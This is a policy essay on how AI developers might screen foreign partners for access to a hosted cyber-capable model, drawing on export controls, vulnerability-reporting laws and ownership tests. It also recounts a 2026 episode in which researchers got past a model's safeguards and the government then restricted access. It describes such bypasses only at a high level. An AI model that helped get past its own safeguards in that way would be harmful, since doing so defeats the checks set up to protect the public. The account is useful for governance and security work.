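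Vietnam might be the next country to change groups. President Trump said in February that he would direct agencies to consider removing it from D:1 and D:3, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Vietnam Eyes Strategic Tech Leap* (2026). Vietnam's deputy prime minister was still asking for the removal at the end of August (VietNamNet, *Đề nghị Mỹ xem xét công nhận Việt Nam*, 2026). If Vietnam were removed from both groups, the Hanoi contractor could get the tool on the same terms as a firm in Osaka.

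Official lists can also conflict temporarily. The State Department ended its arms embargo on Cambodia in November 2025, but Commerce did not remove the country from D:5 until February 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). Under Commerce's own footnote, the State Department's list takes priority when the two differ. A developer that had copied the D:5 column into its screening software would have misclassified Cambodia for about three months.

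Singapore shows why a developer shouldn't take a list from one field and use it in another. It is in none of the D groups, so ACE treats it much like Japan. But in November 2026 Commerce named Singapore, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, as a place from which advanced chips were unusually likely to be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore requires licences for chips going there, with an exemption for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Both assessments could be right, because smuggling chips and misusing a hacking tool are different offences. The viewer company, which is run from Singapore, would face a looser or stricter standard depending on which list the developer used.

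### Did the controls stop spyware?

Threatpost named Gamma International, which made FinFisher, and Hacking Team as the kind of sellers the rules were meant to restrain. Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold governments spyware called Remote Control System. In February 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named 21 governments it suspected of using the spyware, including those of Sudan and Ethiopia.

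Italy briefly halted Hacking Team's exports late in 2014 over human rights concerns, then let them resume. The European Union's version of the Wassenaar entries took effect at the start of 2015. That spring Italy gave the company a global licence, which let it sell to many countries without separate approval for each sale. In July a hacker published the company's emails and contracts, which confirmed that Sudan and Ethiopia had been customers. Italy revoked the global licence at the end of March 2016, so the company then needed approval for each sale outside the EU.

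The sale to Sudan took place before the new controls existed, so it doesn't show that they failed. The global licence is stronger evidence against them. Italian officials granted it more than a year after Citizen Lab had published its list, and withdrew it only after a criminal had exposed the company's records. But the licensing system did give the government another way to respond to the leak, by withdrawing the licence.

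The wider trade continued. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or digital forensics tools from commercial firms between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 56 had bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. Israel is outside Wassenaar but licenses such exports under its own law, so a lack of licensing does not explain most of those sales. It is more likely that governments often approved of the trade.

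This count can't show how many sales the controls prevented, because a refused buyer may never appear in it. American trade data don't show this either. In 2020 exporters made 980 shipments, worth $39 million, in the older product categories that the 2021 rule affected, and 120 of these went to countries in D:1 or D:5. But the bureau had no figures for the new categories, which include the tools for building and delivering exploits, so it estimated from general statistics on computer services.

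Ruiu said in 2015 that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys." The second half overstates the case, since Italy eventually restricted Hacking Team. But the harm to defenders was immediate and is well documented, while there is little evidence of benefits.

An AI developer that hosts its model can cut off a customer that turns out to be like Sudan. The Italian government could not do this, because Hacking Team's customers ran the spyware themselves, and revoking an export licence did not disable the copies they already had. But the developer has much the same temptation to keep a paying customer, and Italy's example suggests that it should decide in advance what evidence would lead it to end a customer's access.

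### What an AI developer can borrow

ACE's best idea is that no single fact about an applicant decides the result. The developer would reject the Vietnamese hospital if it looked only at the country, and would treat banks in Tokyo and Tehran alike if it looked only at the type of organization. The order of the steps also saves work, because country and legal status are easy to check, and an exporter can often skip the harder questions about affiliation when the first answers raise no concerns.

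Like ACE, a developer could consider whether applicants act for a government, which would probably catch more risky applicants than asking about nationality. The developer would ask a security firm who its government clients are and whether it will use the model in their work. Anthropic's caution about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers covers part of this. But a firm that earns a tenth of its income from an intelligence service might not count as "mainly" serving it, and could still give that service everything it finds.

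The exemption for disclosure carries over especially well to model access. A developer could refuse the Chinese security firm access to the model and still tell the firm about flaws in its own products, at least those that a patch will soon make public anyway. If the firm must report unfixed flaws to its government, the developer may want to shorten the time between telling the firm and the release of the fix. The exemption has to be in place before anyone needs it. Google and HP objected in 2015 largely because defenders would have had to seek permission during urgent work.

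ACE's favoured classes need more care. Under ACE, it was reasonable to assume that a hospital would test only its own systems, since it has little reason to do anything else. But an intruder who took over the hospital's account could use a capable model to find new flaws in any software, whereas most testing tools mainly exploit known flaws. A hospital with weak security could therefore be a more dangerous partner than a well-run security firm in a less trusted country. It would usually be safer to scan hospitals' software for them and send them the fixes.

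### What does not carry over

Wassenaar's entries apply to tools "specially designed" for working with intrusion software. The phrase covers a spyware control panel but not an ordinary laptop, although an attacker needs both. It doesn't help distinguish between uses of a general AI model, because the same weights can write an exploit or translate a patient leaflet and were not specially designed for either. GPT-5.6-Cyber comes closer to the definition, because OpenAI trained it to refuse fewer requests about hacking. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one set of weights, so a rule based only on the item would have to treat them alike.

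A developer therefore has to attach its conditions to the level of access. This is true whether or not hosted access legally counts as an export, because the developer still needs to know what each partner can do with the model.

Step 5 also works differently for a hosted model. Under ACE, the exporter's knowledge counts "at the time of export", when it knows only what the buyer has told it and what it has found out itself. It may never learn how the buyer uses the tool. The developer of a hosted model can keep learning how a partner uses it after granting access. If the Japanese bank starts asking for ways into a rival's payment system, the developer has reason to know of the misuse from that day and can't excuse ignoring it on the grounds that it approved the bank's application in good faith six months earlier.

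Approving each transfer individually would be unworkable. Google expected to need up to tens of thousands of licences for its human engineers' work, and a single partner could send a model that many requests in a week. HP gave up on one contest because it couldn't get licences within minutes. A developer has to approve the partner once, for a defined kind of work, and then check whether the partner's requests fit.

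## How much should a partner's country and owners count?

A developer that approves a partner once, for a defined kind of work, needs the partner to remain free to keep its promises. A government can remove that freedom by law, and an owner can do so by replacing the managers. Screening rules often treat these risks as one and look for any connection to a disfavoured country. They should be assessed separately, because an owner can sign an agreement to stay out of the work, but no agreement exempts a partner from the law of the place where its staff are based.

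### China's two-day rule

Since 1 September 2021, companies that supply software or hardware in China have had to report each security flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report includes the product and version, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do. The deadline applies even if no fix exists and no one has exploited the flaw.

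A manufacturer in Shanghai might build the volunteers' X-ray code into its hospital viewers, so that any flaw in the code is also a flaw in the viewers. If the volunteers warn the manufacturer at the start of a 30-day embargo, the ministry will know about the flaw by the third day, about four weeks before the public does, and the volunteers may never find out that it knows.

Duan and Xie's (2021) *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* describes another clause, which bars people who search for flaws from giving undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the product's provider. A Chinese security firm could therefore tell the volunteers what it had found, but not Anthropic or the other Glasswing partners. It might even break the clause just by using a hosted model, since its findings would appear on the developer's servers in another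 country. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* summarizes the clause as a ban on disclosure to foreign entities, but omits the exception that keeps ordinary coordinated disclosure legal.

Lawyers and researchers disagree about who has to report. Duan and Xie read the two-day duty as falling only on a product's provider, with the state merely encouraging everyone else to report. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, extends the duty to network operators, which could include a bank or a hospital. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) go further, writing that companies doing business in China must report flaws in the products they use as well as the ones they make. A Chinese hospital that used an American model to find a flaw in an American database could keep quiet under the first reading but would have to report the flaw under the other two.

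A provider that refuses to correct its conduct, or whose failure has severe consequences, pays a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000). No large company would give up an important secret to avoid a fine that small. But the ministry has other ways to apply pressure, and it used them on Alibaba before the end of the year.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

Log4j is a free component that records what a program does, and an enormous number of programs contain it. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered a flaw in it that let an outsider take control of those programs. Chen told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology heard about the flaw from someone else on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j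 vulnerability*. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in sharing information about security threats.

Chen followed the customs of coordinated disclosure, and Alibaba may also have stayed within the law. Log4j belongs to Apache, and if Duan and Xie are correct, outsiders had no duty to report its flaws. The South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* likewise said the new law "encourages" companies to tell the government first. The penalty also fits this interpretation, because the ministry withdrew a privilege instead of imposing a fine. Alternatively, Alibaba may have had Log4j in its own products and therefore been required to report the flaw. The published accounts don't establish which interpretation is correct.

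It makes little difference to a developer whether the duty is broader than the lawyers thought or the ministry punishes companies that fail to do what is officially optional. If an applicant's lawyers wrote that it need not report flaws in other people's software, they would be right in the second case, but in either case their letter would be a poor guide to what the applicant will do next time.

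### Where the reports go

In a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cary and Del Rosso tried to trace what happens to the reports after companies file them. The industry ministry passes them to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to China's national emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC. The centre shares flaws with a group of outside organizations so that they can protect their customers. The group includes the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. It also includes Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect to the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

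The intelligence service also runs its own database, with 151 member companies. Cary and Del Rosso estimate that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They calculated these totals from members' quotas, so the figures are the minimums required, and nobody has counted the flaws actually supplied. Of the 103 companies they could identify on the industry ministry's membership lists, 48 were also members of the intelligence service's database.

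*China's Cyber Capabilities* (USCC, 2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded that China's Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Some of the best evidence is older than the two-day rule. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, found signs that the ministry's vulnerability database was delaying publication of severe flaws while hackers used them. Microsoft judged in 2022 that the new rule had "likely" increased Chinese groups' use of zero-days, but it had less than a year of data.

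Cary and Del Rosso add indirect evidence. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer that reported its own flaws as required said the ministry had sent it no reports of flaws that others had found in its products. If the reporting system were mainly meant to get flaws fixed, the manufacturer should have been the first to hear about them. Poor administration could explain some of this, and Cary and Del Rosso think the new system did have bureaucratic trouble. They document how reported flaws can reach the intelligence service, but they don't trace a particular attack to those reports. I think that is enough for a developer deciding what to assume about an unfixed flaw, though not enough to accuse any one company.

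AI access would increase the number of vulnerabilities reported. A Chinese supplier that found as many bugs as Cloudflare did with Mythos Preview would have to report every security flaw among them to the ministry. It might file as many reports in a few weeks as the intelligence service's 151 members are required to send that service in a year.

### What other governments can demand

The European Union now has a reporting law too, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers that sell in the EU to report flaws that attackers are already using. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, quotes the definition, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the flaw without the system owner's permission. This reporting requirement doesn't apply to a flaw that a partner finds with Mythos if nobody has attacked it.

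Once the duty applies, the manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send general information and a first assessment. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the reports go to ENISA and to a national response team, which passes them to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The recipients are authorities, although Brombach calls this a public report. If the product is sold throughout the EU, 27 national teams must be trusted with a flaw that hasn't been fixed, though at least one attacker already knows about it. The first team can delay passing the report on in exceptional circumstances.

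Britain has no general duty to report unfixed flaws. However, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a technical capability notice ordering a telecommunications operator, which the Act defines broadly, to maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants. This can include removing encryption that the operator applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the operator may not reveal it without permission. In early 2025 Britain reportedly used such a notice to demand access to encrypted backups that Apple couldn't read. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers and went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which refused to keep the existence of the case secret.

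A British partner under such a notice might have to keep its own product weaker than the developer believed, without disclosing this, but it would not have to hand over a list of flaws.

Cary and Del Rosso point out that reporting flaws to the government is largely voluntary in the United States. American agencies can still obtain data with warrants and secret intelligence orders. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, they can use a warrant to get data that an American provider controls on servers abroad. That probably includes whatever a foreign partner sends to a hosted model, so a Korean company that uploads its source code to Claude has its own reason to worry that the provider could be forced to hand it over.

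American agencies also find and buy flaws, and sometimes keep them. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several departments weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the danger of leaving it open. The process favours telling the manufacturer, and each year officials reconsider the flaws they have kept. The National Security Agency reportedly kept one Windows flaw for more than five years. The agency's exploit for that flaw leaked, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts in England.

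The table compares the four systems.

| | China | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A provider learns of a flaw in its product | Reliable evidence of an attack | A minister's notice to one operator | A warrant or order for particular data or help |
| Detail demanded | Product, version, technical nature, likely harm | A warning, then a general description, then a full report after the fix | A lasting ability to carry out warrants | Whatever the order specifies |
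| Recipient | Industry ministry, then police ministry and CNCERT/CC | National response teams and ENISA | The agencies that hold the warrants | The agency that obtained the order |
| Offensive use | An intelligence office can receive the reports | The Act authorizes none | Warrants can authorize hacking, and agencies may keep flaws they find | Agencies may keep flaws they find or buy |
| Remedy in court | A lawsuit is possible on paper, with little prospect in a security matter | National courts | Tribunal, partly in secret | Federal courts, sometimes under a gag order |

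The event that triggers a report matters most. Europe's first deadline is shorter than China's, so a developer that compared only deadlines would rank the two in the wrong order. China's rule covers flaws that no attacker has used yet, and an AI model finds these in large numbers. The other three governments would learn of them only by singling out a partner or after an attack.

None of these governments has renounced hacking, and a developer that excluded every country whose intelligence agencies keep zero-days would have to exclude its own. It can instead ask whether a country's law requires every supplier to pass vulnerabilities to those agencies.

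### Registration is a poor guide to legal duties

Cary and Del Rosso found a few foreign manufacturers among the companies that report flaws in their own products to the Chinese ministry's industrial database. A German company that sells factory controllers in China could therefore have the same reporting duty as a manufacturer in Shanghai, and screening based only on where a company is registered would miss it. Microsoft asks MAPP applicants about reporting duties, which should identify such companies.

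A partner's country should count heavily if it requires companies to report software flaws to the state. The developer should then assume that the state will read whatever the partner learns about flaws in its own products, however honest the partner is. Giving that partner direct access to a powerful model would be a mistake, though sending it a report shortly before a fix comes out may still do more good than harm. Otherwise, the country should count for much less than the applicant's security and its ability to fix flaws.

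A large company can sometimes separate the two. The German manufacturer could give access only to staff in Germany and withhold findings from its Chinese subsidiary until the fix is ready. Chinese lawyers would have to judge whether the ministry would accept that the company "learned" of the flaw only when its subsidiary did, and after the Alibaba case it would be risky for them to promise that it would.

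### Counting shares

Most ownership tests use a threshold of 50%. Under American sanctions law, if sanctioned people together own at least 50% of a company, directly or indirectly, the company is sanctioned too, even if it isn't on a sanctions list.

The Treasury can treat a firm as blocked even when a sanctioned person's indirect share of it is below 50%. For example, if a sanctioned businessman owns 50% of a holding company in Cyprus, which owns 50% of a software firm in Vienna, multiplying the shares gives him 25% of the firm. But the Treasury treats the holding company as fully blocked, so its 50% stake counts in full and the software firm is blocked too. If he sells 1% of the holding company to a friend, neither company is blocked under this rule.

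Anthropic adopted a similar test for all its services in September 2025. It had already refused to serve some countries, including China, and now it also barred organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries. It reasoned that such companies face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services wherever they operate. Anthropic's threshold is "more than 50%" and the Treasury's is "50% or more", so a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Korean company would meet the Treasury's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy also has broader language about control, which might still bar the venture.

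The viewer company would pass easily. An Abu Dhabi fund owns most of it, but the United Arab Emirates is not one of the places Anthropic refuses to serve.

A 50% ownership threshold is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it misses a good deal of influence. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. Investment funds raise the opposite problem, since the investors may provide nearly all the money while the managers cast all the votes. The threshold also doesn't account for the influence of a lender who can call in a loan or a customer who provides half the revenue.

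### The affiliates rule is on hold

The US Commerce Department tried to bring the 50% test into export control. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods or technology. Until September 2025 the list covered only the organizations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The department's affiliates rule then extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, "individually or in aggregate" (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates*, 2025). If one listed company held 30% of a firm in Kraków and another held 25%, the firm needed the same licences as its owners.

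The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but the government suspended it for a year from 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. As of early December 2026, the Kraków firm's ownership does not trigger a licence requirement, but it may once the suspension ends.

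For ownership below 50%, the suspended rule relied on warning signs. Cleary Gottlieb's *US Significantly Expands Export Control Restricted Party Lists to Reach Affiliates* reports that a significant minority stake or shared board members would count as a "Red Flag". An exporter that saw one had to resolve the doubt, find an exception or apply for a licence. This is a better design than the 50% threshold alone, because it would at least prompt a question about the ByteDance arrangement. A developer can adopt it whatever happens in January.

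### What the chip rule checks

In November 2026 Commerce took a different approach to advanced chips. Its new rule requires a licence to export them to any data centre in the world that will supply a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

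Under the rule, whether a licence is required depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Chip exporters and data centres must also investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the countries concerned, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. So a 10% Chinese shareholder does not by itself create a licence requirement, but the seller is supposed to know about it.

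It also covers changes after the chips are delivered. If a data centre received its chips lawfully and later starts serving a Chinese-owned company above the threshold, it needs a licence then. AI developers should copy this, because a company that was Swedish when it joined may have a new parent company by the next model release.

The chip rule governs hardware and computing power, so it doesn't decide who may query Mythos. Its headquarters test is also weak, because founders can move a headquarters to Singapore while the engineers stay in Shenzhen, where Chinese officials can pressure them.

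### Agreement in place of exclusion

The Pentagon buys secret technology from companies with foreign owners, and it has rules for doing so safely. An American company that wants to handle classified work must disclose foreign ownership, control or influence. The standard questionnaire has long covered foreign shareholdings of 5% or more, foreign directors, foreign debts, and whether at least 5% of revenue comes from a single foreign source or at least 30% from all foreign sources combined.

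A worrying answer doesn't necessarily end the application. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign owner has:

- For a minority owner that cannot appoint a director, the board may only have to pass a resolution that shuts the owner out of classified matters.
- An owner with a seat on the board but no effective control signs a security control agreement, which brings in independent American directors.
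- An owner with effective control can keep its seats under a special security agreement, with tighter limits on what the company may see.
- Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the owner gives up nearly all its votes to cleared American citizens and keeps little more than the profits.

BAE Systems, Inc., one of the Pentagon's larger suppliers, belongs to a British company and works under a special security agreement. A 50% ownership test would have excluded it.

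A similar arrangement could work for the viewer company. The Abu Dhabi fund could promise in writing not to request findings, the company could put an independent director in charge of the project, and the programmers in Kraków could report only to that director. If the fund refused to sign, that might suggest it wanted to be able to request findings.

The Pentagon's method is hard for a developer to copy for two reasons. The government can back its agreements with inspectors, security clearances and criminal penalties, while a developer has only a contract and the ability to cut off access. The method also addresses only a company's owners, not the laws of the country where it operates. BAE's American subsidiary is subject to American law, so the British government would have to act through the parent company, which the agreement prevents. A subsidiary in Shanghai would still have to file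 its vulnerability report within two days under Chinese law, even if its directors were independent.

### SK Telecom, test by test

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, joined Project Glasswing in June 2026. Within days, the White House told Anthropic to remove the company over alleged ties to China. The chipmaker SK hynix, Samsung and a public body, the Korea Internet & Security Agency, joined in the same expansion, according to *SKT, '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류···'삼전·하이닉스'와 동승* (강, 2026).

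The carrier does very little business in China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that SK Telecom had about $1.9 million of revenue and seven employees there in 2024. The company's *Sustainability Report 2025* gives total revenue of 17.1 trillion won, or around $12 billion, so China accounts for less than 0.02% of it.

In 2004, SK Telecom set up a wireless venture in China called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. Two years later it bought $1 billion of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which it converted into a stake of about 6.6% and sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. It still lists an investment in UNISK worth roughly $17 million. SK Group's larger Chinese interests, in industries including semiconductors and energy, belong to other companies in the group.

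| Test | What decides it | Result for SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| 50% ownership, as in sanctions law or Anthropic's policy | The largest shareholder is SK Inc., a Korean company with about 30% | Passes |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Seoul | Passes |
| Pentagon-style revenue question | Under 0.02% of revenue from China | Passes |
| Warning signs below 50% | Whether any Chinese party has a large stake or shares directors; none reported | Probably passes |
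| Duty to report flaws to China | What the Beijing office and UNISK supply to customers | The company would have to answer |
| "Ties to China" | UNISK, the Beijing office, the group's investments | Fails on a broad reading |

Passing a 50% test on Chinese ownership reveals little about SK Telecom, which could hardly fail because Korean law generally caps foreign shareholdings in a carrier at 49%. The test also overlooks that a shareholder can control a company without owning a majority. SK Inc. owns about 30% of SK Telecom, and everyone, including the officials who worried about the group's Chinese interests, treats it as the parent. SK Telecom would still pass if a Chinese company held that 30%.

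### What a "ties" test lets in

The company said there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China", according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. This denial is too strong if taken literally, because the company's own sustainability report lists a holding company in Beijing. But the public evidence is consistent with the narrower claim that no one in China controls the company.

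The disagreement is possible because "ties" has no fixed meaning. Almost all of SK Telecom's known ties to China are Korean-owned assets there. These give the Chinese government no votes in the group, but they could give it leverage, since it could threaten the assets unless the group did it a favour. That is a reasonable worry. By the same reasoning, though, SK hynix should have worried officials more, because its large memory-chip factories in Wuxi and Dalian are a good part of the interests that counted against SK Telecom, its sister company. Tom's Hardware mentions no order to remove SK hynix.

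Apple, one of Glasswing's launch partners, sold about $67 billion of goods and services in Greater China in its 2024 financial year, some 35,000 times SK Telecom's Chinese revenue. Being American makes Apple more accountable, because a US court can reach its managers if they give in to pressure, but it doesn't reduce the company's ties to China.

Equipment could also count as a tie. LG Uplus, a rival Korean carrier, uses gear from the Chinese company Huawei in both its fixed and mobile networks. LG Uplus told Asia Business Daily that it had never applied for Mythos. If it had, an official could have judged Huawei's equipment a closer tie than a $17 million investment, or decided that buying equipment didn't count, because the word "tie" is too vague to rule out either decision.

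Officials may have had unpublished intelligence about SK Telecom, and a carrier that handles millions of people's calls may attract spies more than a chipmaker does. Either would be a legitimate reason. A developer applying its own test should have to write down how the harm would happen, including which Chinese body could pressure which person at the applicant, what threat it could use, and what that person could hand over. For SK Telecom, the reported facts suggest a modest risk through seven employees and an old joint venture, and keeping the model and its findings away from both would remove most of that risk.

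That exercise might also have revealed a more serious problem. In 2025 the company disclosed that its network had been breached, and investigators found that the intruders had taken SIM card data for nearly 27 million subscribers. An intruder in a partner's network can read flaw reports no matter who owns the partner, and none of the ownership tests would have detected the breach.

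## Can the developer's own government overrule its choices?

In practice, the government can overrule the developer quickly. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access, then forbade it to give any foreign national access to its newest models, and two weeks later decided which organizations could regain access first. It is still unclear whether the law allowed the ban, because the government lifted it before any court ruled.

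### Fifty late names

Most of what is known about the days before the ban comes from anonymous sources. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations due to get early access, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. Anthropic then told officials that it had given access to about 50 more, but took several days to name them. During the delay, the administration began to review export controls. When the names arrived, officials found a South Korean telephone company among them.

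Asia Business Daily attributes this account to two unnamed White House officials, who also said the administration had been considering controls for several weeks. Those details are hard to reconcile unless Anthropic sent the second list well before it announced Glasswing's expansion in early June. The two lists total about 161 organizations, close to the roughly 150 in that expansion.

Wired identified the company as SK Telecom in a report reprinted in AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said the White House had asked for the company's removal shortly after the expansion. Anthropic complied at once, and officials did not threaten export controls at that stage. A person close to the administration told Wired that the affair and what happened next convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic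 to protect its best models.

### Amazon's warning and the directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the next few days, based on several news reports. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so it is unclear who prompted the test.

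Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. The officials included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Accounts differ on how the calls ended. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote publicly that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. These accounts could both be true if the two sides argued for hours about a bug before officials issued the short ultimatum.

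Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for every customer.

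Sacks said the bypass was the reason for the ban because it made a cyber weapon usable. Other explanations have weaker sources. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same bypass, but Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. The government was also in a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. Sacks denied that this played a part, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban.

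The bypass explains the ban on Fable 5 better than the ban on Mythos 5. Mythos 5 partners already had a model with fewer safeguards by design, so a way past Fable 5's filters gave them nothing new. Worries about who those partners were would explain why the ban also covered Mythos 5, but officials may have treated the two models as one because they have the same weights.

### Anthropic's objections

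Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected first to the evidence. Officials had described the bypass only verbally, and it consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

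Anthropic also objected to the standard for recalling models. It doubts that any developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass, so it argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would halt nearly all releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected to the procedure and wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

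The first objection assumes that the government should control only what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts this with controlling any model that has a dangerous ability, whatever other tools are available. The case for the stricter approach is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That argument is strong for weights that anyone can download but weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can still cut off access.

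### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made enough progress for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex to his letter listed these partners, more than 100 American institutions including large companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

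Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

| Period in 2026 | Licence required | Customers who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | None | The public (Fable 5) and a few Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
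| 12 to 26 June | For any foreign national, for both models | None |
| 26 to 30 June | As before, except for listed institutions using Mythos 5 | The listed institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From 1 July | None | The public (Fable 5) and a set of US organizations (Mythos 5) |

Foreign Glasswing partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when they could have it. If the maker of the hospital viewers had been a partner, it would have lost access on 12 June and been left off the 26 June list because it isn't American. In July it would still have been waiting for access, even though no published rule prohibited it from using the model.

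### What the letter relied on

Lutnick's June directive was an is-informed letter, a notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. It takes effect immediately, and the department does not have to publish it or invite comments first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that officials had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

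The law firm Mayer Brown identified the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- 15 CFR 744.22(b), part of the export regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

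Neither provision fits the ban well. The export regulation concerns particular countries, but the ban applied worldwide, to civilians as well as intelligence officers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

The Act also requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the government treats something as an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had completed both steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

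### Is using a hosted model an export?

Suppose a programmer at the viewer company's office in Kraków sends code to Mythos 5 in Virginia, and the model replies that the code never checks a certain number. The reply goes to Poland, but the model's weights stay in Virginia. Whether the developer needs a licence may depend on whether the law covers the reply or the weights.

If the programmer were a Polish citizen working in Texas, the government would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if the programmer's access counts as a "release" of controlled technology or source code. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, so some immigrants could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 in June if Anthropic had been able to identify them.

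Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is probably not a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, since it does not reveal the technology. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

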